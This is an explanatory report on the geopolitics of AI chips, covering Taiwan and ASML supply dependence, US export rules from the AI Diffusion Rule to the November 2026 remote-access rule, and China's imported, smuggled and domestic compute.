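Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, so a war or blockade would cut off most new AI accelerators. Bloomberg Economics estimates that its worst scenario, a war between the United States and China, would cost the world economy $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026).

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. It modelled a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains, using *input-output tables*, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry. The tables make it possible to count chips that companies buy indirectly. If a carmaker spends 1% of its budget on chips and 10% on electronic parts, and chips make up a fifth of the cost of those parts, its full dependence is:

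1% + (10% × 20%) = 3%

The same calculation can also cover the suppliers' suppliers. China's exposure is high, probably because its factories put chips into so many of the world's electronic goods.

The ratio of 2.7 covers the whole economy, so it doesn't mean that a crisis would hurt Chinese AI developers 2.7 times as much as American ones. In AI, the United States may have more to lose, since it buys most of the advanced chips that Taiwan makes. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's suppliers.

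Spending is also an imperfect measure of dependence, because a missing part worth a few cents can stop a production line. In 2025 a dispute between the Netherlands and China over the chipmaker Nexperia interrupted supplies of simple, cheap chips, and the European Commission cites an estimate of €5 billion in lost output.

There seems to be no estimate for Europe on the same scale as Epoch AI's 2.7. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* instead uses input-output tables to map which countries and industries depend on foreign chips. Oxford Economics' *Measuring cross-country exposure to China-Taiwan tensions* ranks countries with an index, in which technologically advanced economies and Taiwan's neighbours are the most exposed.

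The EU used €55 billion worth of chips in 2024 and imported nearly four fifths of them. China and Taiwan supplied 35% of the imports. These figures exclude chips that arrive inside finished products such as servers. Europe depends almost entirely on imports for AI accelerators, and Soares (2026) points out in *The EU's AI boom could undermine its own chip strategy* that building more AI data centres in Europe will increase demand for imported chips.

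### What Europe supplies

Europe has a strong position in only one part of the AI supply chain. Izsak, Simmonds and colleagues (2026), in *Study on the EU's critical digital capacities deployment beyond 2027*, examined Europe's position in digital technology for the European Commission. They work at the consultancy Technopolis Group, and the Commission hasn't adopted their views as its own. The Science Talk reproduces their figures for eight parts of the chain:

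| Segment | European market share (2023) | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Under 5% | Stable |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Over 15% | Rising |
| AI chip design | Under 2% | Falling |
| AI chip manufacturing | Under 5% | Stable |
| Cloud infrastructure and supercomputers | Under 5% | Stable |
| Foundation models | 5–15% | Rising |
| AI applications | 5–15% | Rising |
| AI services | 5–15% | Rising |

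These numbers are from 2023, and several of the ranges are so wide that a share could double and still fall within them. McKinsey's *Time to place our bets* uses the same eight segments and gives matching results, so the two sources are probably not independent. The table in The Science Talk puts Europe's share of EUV lithography at 80% to 90%, which can't be right if ASML is the only company that makes the machines. The figure may describe lithography in general, where the European Commission puts European suppliers' share at about 92%.

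The Commission also puts Europe's share of the broader market for wafer-making equipment below 10%, behind the United States with about 40%, Japan with 28% and South Korea with 24%. That seems inconsistent with the "over 15%" in the table, unless the lower figure excludes lithography. Either way, a chip factory needs many machines that Europe doesn't make.

According to Izsak and colleagues, the EU's share of the world's digital technology output fell from 22% in 2013 to 18% in 2023, while the American share rose from 30% to 38%. Even so, 48% of the 380 European firms surveyed in the study thought they were ahead of their global competitors in their ability to innovate, and only 25% thought they were behind.

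### Could Europe use ASML as leverage?

Because nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML, some Europeans see the company as a source of bargaining power. If the US government threatened to cut off Europe's supply of accelerators or cloud services, European governments could threaten to withhold the machines needed to make future accelerators. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* argues that the EU should aim to be indispensable by building on strengths like this, instead of trying to make everything itself. All 27 member states have endorsed indispensability as a goal. In the more optimistic scenario in *Europe 2031*, Europe uses its place in the supply chain to obtain more American chips, which helps raise its share of the world's AI compute to 15%.

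Pham and Scholten (2026) suggest in *The Chain of Peace* that chipmakers' dependence on ASML's machines could help deter a war over Taiwan. This would work only if an attacker believed it couldn't run the captured factories without Dutch support.

The idea that ASML provides leverage has some merit, because the company couldn't be replaced within ten years and its order book doesn't depend on any one country. When the US government tightened its rules in December 2024, ASML (2024) said it didn't expect any effect on long-term demand, because it bases its forecasts on global demand for wafers, not on where the factories are. While its machines are scarce, ASML could sell any that it refused to one customer to buyers elsewhere.

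The threat would be hard to carry out against the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts and technology, including the light source from San Diego. The US government could block those parts, and under its foreign direct product rule it already claims authority over some foreign-made goods that use American technology. Evertiq, an electronics news site, reports that ASML needed an export licence to ship some of its DUV machines to China for this reason. ASML would have great difficulty building EUV machines without American help, so each side could stop production. The European Commission says that Europe's strength in lithography "depends on coordination with the United States".

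A refusal would also harm companies outside the United States. Most of the machines that make American AI chips are in Taiwan and South Korea, so Dutch officials would have to deny equipment to TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung to put pressure on Washington. European data centres buy the same chips. If supply fell, American companies that can pay more and have placed larger orders would probably get most of what remained, leaving European buyers to wait longer.

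A halt in machine deliveries would take years to have its full effect, because factories could keep using the machines they already have. On the illustrative numbers above, 300 machines with half their output going to AI could produce chips for about 40 GW a year. The world's AI computing capacity is due to grow by about 36 GW in 2026, from 30 GW to 66 GW. Without any new deliveries, it could therefore keep growing by about as much each year as it does now, but not at the faster pace developers are counting on. The US government could retaliate much faster by stopping chip shipments, restricting design software or ordering cloud companies to cut off European customers.

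Withholding maintenance would work sooner, because EUV machines need regular servicing and spare parts, and a factory would lose output as its machines broke down. New factories are also vulnerable because they have no older machines to fall back on. Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk's companies are planning, is due to receive its first EUV machine in mid-2027, according to another headline in Bits&Chips. A delay there would affect an American project directly and do little harm to Europe's chip supply.

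Europe could therefore use ASML to make an American cut-off more damaging to the United States, or to ask for something in return when it cooperates on export controls. This leverage is of little use in an emergency, because Europe would feel the consequences before the United States did.

### American pressure on the Netherlands

So far the United States has used ASML as leverage against China more than Europe has used it against anyone. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML ship EUV machines to Chinese customers. It has also tried to keep control of export decisions, and in September 2024 it took over the licensing of two DUV models that had come under US rules, as The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) describes. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has complained that American demands have become more "economically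 motivated" and that the national security case for them is getting harder to make.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The servicing ban would cover even machines that Chinese factories bought legally years ago. It would also speed up China's efforts to make its own DUV machines, the part of ASML's business that Chinese competitors are closest to matching.

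Dutch ministers went to Washington about the bill at least twice in the first half of 2026. After the second trip, NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated. The cabinet has also sought support in Brussels. In November it formally rejected the bill, citing Dutch sovereignty and the economic risks. It considered the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and could end ASML's business in China altogether (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

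American officials could also put pressure on ASML through Germany. ASML has no other source for Zeiss's mirrors or Trumpf's lasers, so a restriction on either supplier could stop it from building EUV machines even if the Dutch government refused to cooperate. The same dependence means the Netherlands couldn't use ASML as leverage if Germany opposed it.

In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to the US Congress that the MATCH Act would damage the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The reported Dutch response has been protests and lobbying, with no threat to withhold machines from American or Taiwanese factories. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

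## US export rules for AI chips, 2025–2026

A seller may need permission from the US Commerce Department to ship an AI chip that never enters the United States, such as a B300 that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to a data centre in Malaysia. US law covers such chips because of the technology used to make them. The government has changed its rules several times since January 2025, and the latest version, in force since 19 November 2026, applies to companies that rent AI chips as well as those that buy them.

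### How American law reaches a chip abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover exports from the United States, *reexports* from one foreign country to another, and *in-country transfers*, in which an item stays in one foreign country but gets a new user or a new use. For advanced AI chips, any of the three can require a licence. The rules apply to the chip whoever holds it, so they bind both Nvidia and a Malaysian reseller with no American staff or owners.

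The *foreign direct product rule* brings Taiwanese-made chips under these regulations. It applies to certain foreign goods if they are the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if they are made in a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Nvidia's B300 qualifies both ways, because Nvidia's engineers use American design software and TSMC's factories use American machines. The US government considers Huawei's accelerators subject to the rule too, although it can't stop Chinese factories from making them. The government used a version of the rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 and wrote one for AI chips in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach again.

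The regulations measure chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The strictest controls on data-centre chips start at 4,800 TPP, so an H100 is far above the line.

Whether such a chip needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will use it and for what. The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS also keeps a list of named companies that need licences wherever they are. In 2023 it added a test based on headquarters. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes this as a worldwide licence requirement for any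 company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in an embargoed country or Macau. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the controls by ordering chips through a subsidiary in Ireland.

Until November 2026, a company that was barred from buying the chips could rent them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. No hardware or software crosses a border when a customer in Shanghai sends a job to a server in Kuala Lumpur. Few people thought rented computing was strategically important at the time, but the decision made much of the headquarters test easy to avoid for AI training.

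### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the rule by default required a licence for advanced AI chips going to any country. Exceptions and quotas then divided countries into three groups.

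| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 partners, including ten EU states | Almost unlimited for companies based in the group |
| Middle | Most other countries, including 17 EU states | Quotas for countries and for approved companies |
| Embargoed | China, Russia and others | Licences normally refused |

The ten favoured EU states were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The middle group included the other 17: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day the rule came out. The rule divided a single market in which companies can normally put a data centre in any member state.

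Each country in the middle group had a basic quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year didn't count toward the quota. Portugal's quota would have covered the 32,000 H100-equivalents now running at Sines, but only about a ninth of the 470,000 planned there for September 2027.

Large companies could avoid the country quotas by obtaining special authorisations, described in Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). A company based in a favoured country could apply for a universal authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, provided it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in favoured countries and no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Companies from middle-group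 countries could apply for national authorisations, each with its own quota. In its questions and answers on the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that chips for authorised companies would not count towards the host country's quota. Microsoft could therefore have expanded in Portugal under its own authorisation, while a Portuguese start-up without one would have had to compete for a share of the national quota.

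The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Without that control, a company could have trained a model in Texas and then copied it to a country where the company couldn't have obtained the chips to train it.

The Biden administration wanted to keep the largest training sites in the United States and allied countries and stop Chinese developers from getting chips through third countries. A quota serves both aims because it limits how many chips a country can receive, and therefore how many can be diverted, even if smugglers go uncaught. But by applying the quota to Poland and Portugal, the administration treated them as risks alongside countries with a record of diversion, and gave the two countries a reason to look for other suppliers.

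### A year without a replacement

In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce them. It promised a replacement, but the old text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, it unintentionally made it unclear whether the headquarters test still applied. The rule had put the two in the same provision, so some exporters could conclude that BIS had stopped enforcing both. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries might then buy chips without a licence. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips were exported during the year in which this was possible. At the end of May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that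 the headquarters test was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied.

BIS didn't try to recover the chips. It let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing them until further notice, provided they otherwise followed the regulations. The guidance doesn't define a bona fide operator (Holland & Knight, 2026). The decision was probably realistic, since shutting down working data centres in countries such as Malaysia would have required those governments' help.

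### Deals with the Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed American licences for advanced AI chips after the US dropped the Diffusion Rule, because the rules from 2023 remained in force. But the US government could offer the two countries more chips than the Diffusion Rule's quotas would have allowed.

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. News agencies reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. The first large approvals for Gulf companies came in November 2025 and were much smaller. The Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia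 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

Negotiated approvals give the US government more leverage than a published quota, because the government can release chips in stages and stop if the buyer breaks its promises. They also make access less predictable. A company planning a data centre for 2028 needs to know whether it will get chips, but that may depend on an investment pledge or on relations between two leaders.

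### H200s for China at a price

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government got 25% of the revenue. The H200 has about the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. The policy became law in January with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS previously presumed it would refuse licences for these sales, but now decides applications case by case.

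Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the technical limits as less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips don't. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each batch, and the buyer must have procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

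The cap still allows large sales. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China. Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so these shipments alone would increase their stock by almost a third.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so it doesn't allow an H200 to go straight from Taiwan to China. The chip first has to enter the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge fees for export licences, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the chips are routed through the United States because an import tariff may be a legal way to collect the same money.

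BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence when a Chinese company wants the same chip for a data centre outside China. A Chinese company's data centre in Shenzhen therefore gets a more lenient review than one in Johor, Malaysia, although American officials would have a much better chance of inspecting the Malaysian site.

In March 2026 news organisations reported on a draft rule that would have brought back nearly worldwide licensing for AI chips. The government never put it into force. By August officials were reportedly working on a rule that Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". The rule issued in November requires licences worldwide for chips that serve large Chinese customers, but adds only five countries to those that need licences because of their location.

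### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Its most important provision requires anyone shipping or transferring advanced AI chips to get a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume of computing power" to a company based in an embargoed country or Macau. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", because a presidential order changed the official term.

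Whether the restriction applies depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The text covers data centres "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the restriction as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s, that is:

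12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in four months and would need more than a year to reach 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With 760 H800s, it would have taken about five months. The rule therefore prevents Chinese developers from renting enough chips for the largest training runs without a license, but they can still rent enough to train a model that would have been near the frontier two years ago.

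BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between them. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources and balance work as one system.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts providing a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company after it has received its chips, the owner or operator has to get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. BIS can require this because a change of use within a country counts as a transfer. The rule regulates what happens to the chip, so the old position that computing services are not exports still stands, at least formally. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving them.

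BIS makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on social media. It reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert the chips. The requirement applies to all customers except companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, which don't need a licence as long as the seller reports the transaction. The rule also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

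Most of Europe now faces looser rules than under the Diffusion Rule. BIS formally repealed the quotas, so Poland and Portugal no longer face a limit that did not apply to Germany and France. It also repealed the control on model weights, although the US government had issued an order on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips still applies worldwide.

BIS also tightened its supervision of chip factories. Under a rule from January 2025, a company that makes or packages an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to overcome that presumption. Two depend on who designed the chip and one on who packaged it. The November rule leaves designers in countries subject to licence requirements with fewer ways to overcome it. A Malaysian company, for example, would find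 it harder to have TSMC make an accelerator it had designed without American approval.

### A Chinese customer in a European data centre

Suppose a Dutch company orders 2,000 H200s for a data centre it is building in Spain, and a Chinese AI developer wants to rent 1,000 of them to train a language model. The rental creates a licence requirement because of who the customer is and because 1,000 H200s have a combined 15.8 million TPP. The location doesn't add one, since Spain is not one of the five countries. If the chip seller knows about the contract, it needs a licence before shipping the chips. If the chips are already in Spain when the developer signs the contract, the Dutch company has to apply for the licence.

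With 700 chips, the total would be 11.1 million TPP and nobody would need a licence. Moving 500 of the 1,000 chips to a site in Portugal would not remove the licence requirement if the two sites are linked. Signing the contract through the developer's Irish subsidiary would not remove it either, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China. If the customer were an online retailer that used all 1,000 chips to recommend products, the exception would apply.

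An American company with the same data centre and the same customer would also need a licence, because the five-country requirement excludes American companies but the control on Chinese customers does not. Ownership does make a difference in Malaysia, as the table shows for newly shipped chips.

| Location | Customer for 1,000 H200s | European owner | American owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Spanish developer | No licence | No licence |
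| Spain | Chinese developer | Licence | Licence |
| Malaysia | Malaysian developer | Licence | No licence, if the seller reports |
| Malaysia | Chinese developer | Licence | Licence |
| Virginia | Chinese developer | No licence under this rule | No licence under this rule |

The last row follows from the scope of the regulations, which do not count sending chips to Virginia or renting them out there as an export. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department under both Biden and Trump has let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in American data centres. If BIS refused the licence for Spain, the Chinese developer in the example could therefore rent chips in Virginia. The training run would go ahead, and the Dutch operator would lose the business to an American site.

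If the American company broke the rule in Spain, the US government could fine it, demand its records and prosecute its managers in the United States. If a Dutch company with no American assets did the same, the government's main penalty would be to block it from buying more chips, which could still ruin a business that depends on Nvidia. That threat will probably lead European data centres to check who owns their customers, as the rule requires, even though no European government has asked them to.

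### Is the rule worth having?

The argument for the remote access rule is strongest if one accepts the older export controls, because there was little point in refusing to sell a thousand chips to a Chinese company while allowing it to rent the same thousand across the border. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the change as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments. The rule lists the military and intelligence uses that BIS fears, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It is also much better targeted than the Diffusion Rule, since a European data centre with no large customers from embargoed countries needs no new licence.

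The gap for data centres in the United States is hard to reconcile with BIS's stated aim of undermining Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models with American chips, since a model trained in Virginia is just as capable as one trained in Spain. American officials can inspect a site in Virginia and shut off a customer there at any time. That could justify the gap if the aim were to keep Chinese training under American supervision rather than to prevent it.

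The January policy on H200s also seems to conflict with the November rule, but only partly. China can apply for chips below 21,000 TPP, while the November rule also covers rented Blackwell chips, which are well above that limit. The US government could consistently want to sell China older hardware and withhold the newest. It is harder to explain why it would be more willing to let H200s go to China than to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia.

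Other critics object to how the government made the rule. The Commerce Department issued it as an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the public can comment, and will accept comments until 19 January 2027. According to the department's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A rule written outside BIS may contain thresholds or definitions that look sensible to security officials but are difficult for a data centre to apply. Morrison Foerster also warn that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may now face questions about contracts it thought were lawful.

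European cloud companies' most concrete complaint is about competition in the five countries. In Singapore, for example, an American company can get new chips by filing a report, while a European rival has to wait for a licence that BIS may refuse. The distinction has some security logic, because BIS can supervise American companies more easily, but it also gives them a commercial advantage in some of the fastest-growing data-centre markets.

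### What BIS can enforce

BIS can't switch off a chip in a foreign data centre and rarely knows what the chip is doing, so the rule relies on sellers and operators to check their customers. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by refusing to ask. But an operator may honestly fail to discover that a customer has a Chinese parent behind a chain of shell companies, or that a customer in Singapore resells its computing time.

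A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. It couldn't easily join the chips into one cluster for a large training run, but it could use them for experiments or to serve a finished model. The limit therefore restricts large training runs more than the other work that takes up most of a developer's compute.

The exception for recommender systems creates a similar problem. A company can use the same accelerators to rank videos one week and train a language model the next, and the operator may see only that the chips are busy. BIS would have to demand usage records or rely on a tip-off to detect the change, and the system does not cover smuggled chips.

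Enforcement abroad also depends on the host government. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Singapore responded cautiously, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Its ministries said that they "do not condone" companies using Singapore to evade other countries' laws and that they were consulting affected businesses, but they didn't promise to enforce the American rule themselves.

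Data centres that keep existing Chinese customers without a licence after February "face future export restrictions". An operator that already has all the chips it needs could accept the restrictions and keep selling its compute for several years, but its site would soon be too small and too slow for leading training runs.

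## China's attempt to replace foreign chips

American export controls prevent China from legally obtaining the newest AI chips. Chinese developers therefore rely on chips from Huawei and other domestic companies, older American chips, smuggled hardware and computing power rented abroad. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, yet in December the best Chinese model was only about three months behind the best public American ones.

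### Where the compute comes from

| Source | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips and legal imports | 1 to 1.2 million | Total to the end of 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Total to the end of 2025 |
| New Huawei chips | 880,000 | 2026 |
| Legal H200 imports | Up to about 1 million allowed | From January 2026 |
| Chips rented abroad | No good estimate | – |

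The first row includes about 220,000 H100-equivalents of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export controls. The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but then the Chinese government restricted imports.

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, calculates that the US rule of January 2026 allows exports of between 787,000 and one million H200 chips to China. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million. Nvidia made about 250,000 for them, then paused production in March while it waited for Chinese import approvals. The Chinese government probably wants to protect demand for domestic chips, so American policy alone doesn't determine how many chips China imports.

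### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total chip smuggling into China in two ways, from the chips that disappear from legitimate trade and from those that appear on China's grey market.

The first estimate is based on indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites.

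Some of those chips may never have reached China, and investigators must have missed many others. The researchers' middle guess is that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion. A much simplified version of their model assumes that half of the alleged chips reached China:

282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 560,000

The full model gives a median of 530,000. But if investigators detect only 10% of smuggling, the simplified version gives 1.4 million, and there is little evidence for choosing one detection rate over another.

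The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 journalists found between 70 and 100 dealers, some selling a few dozen chips a month and others filling single orders of 2,000. This method gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI compute. There is a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

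China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trading restricted chips is legal within China, so importers can declare them openly, while exporters have a reason to hide them. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may not reflect smuggling, because two countries can record the same shipment differently if it passes through Hong Kong.

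Very little of this trade can be traced to individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million in total. A newer, much higher estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which has data showing that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If the mix of chips matched that in OpenAI's data centres, this would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, although the total may include chips that arrived in 2026.

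### Computing rented abroad

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report about Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home.

In August 2026 a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to the release of Kimi K3, a very strong model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Three unnamed people told Reuters that by November Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad before the rules tightened (summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026).

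The remote-access rule followed a week later. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled. Cloud contracts can run for several years, so the sum can't be converted directly into a number of chips, but it suggests that renting was a major source of compute. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run finished models overseas, where they can still rent small clusters without a licence.

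### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei makes roughly a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has on average about a seventh of the computing power.

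Even this output depends heavily on foreign memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The 950PR's slower memory is adequate for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation for each byte read from memory. It is a bigger handicap when a model generates its answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly.

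Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before American controls on it took effect, and Huawei will probably use up its share in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would equal about a million H100s, or 1% of Nvidia's. IFP is more pessimistic about 2026. It estimates that a million H200s would equal four times what China can make itself that year, which implies Chinese output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. The two estimates may differ in how they treat chips with foreign memory.

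### Why memory and lithography set the limit

To separate the two limits, Epoch AI multiplies Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM. Counting only the Ascend chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia's overall advantage is:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The first factor shrinks as CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands. CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and could use 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. But it started late, its HBM is about two generations behind, and American export controls cover some of the equipment for connecting the stacked layers.

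The second factor grows because of lithography. SMIC, which makes Huawei's logic dies, has no EUV machines, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with DUV machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. TSMC should keep roughly that lead until 2030.

Huawei could make up for this with bigger dies, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose that 70% of SMIC's phone chips work, at 137 square millimetres each. With the same density of defects, the share of larger dies that work is:

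0.7^(area ÷ 137)

That gives a yield of 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres and 18% for one of 665. Huawei's dies shrank from about 665 to 400 square millimetres between the 910C and the 950, probably for this reason.

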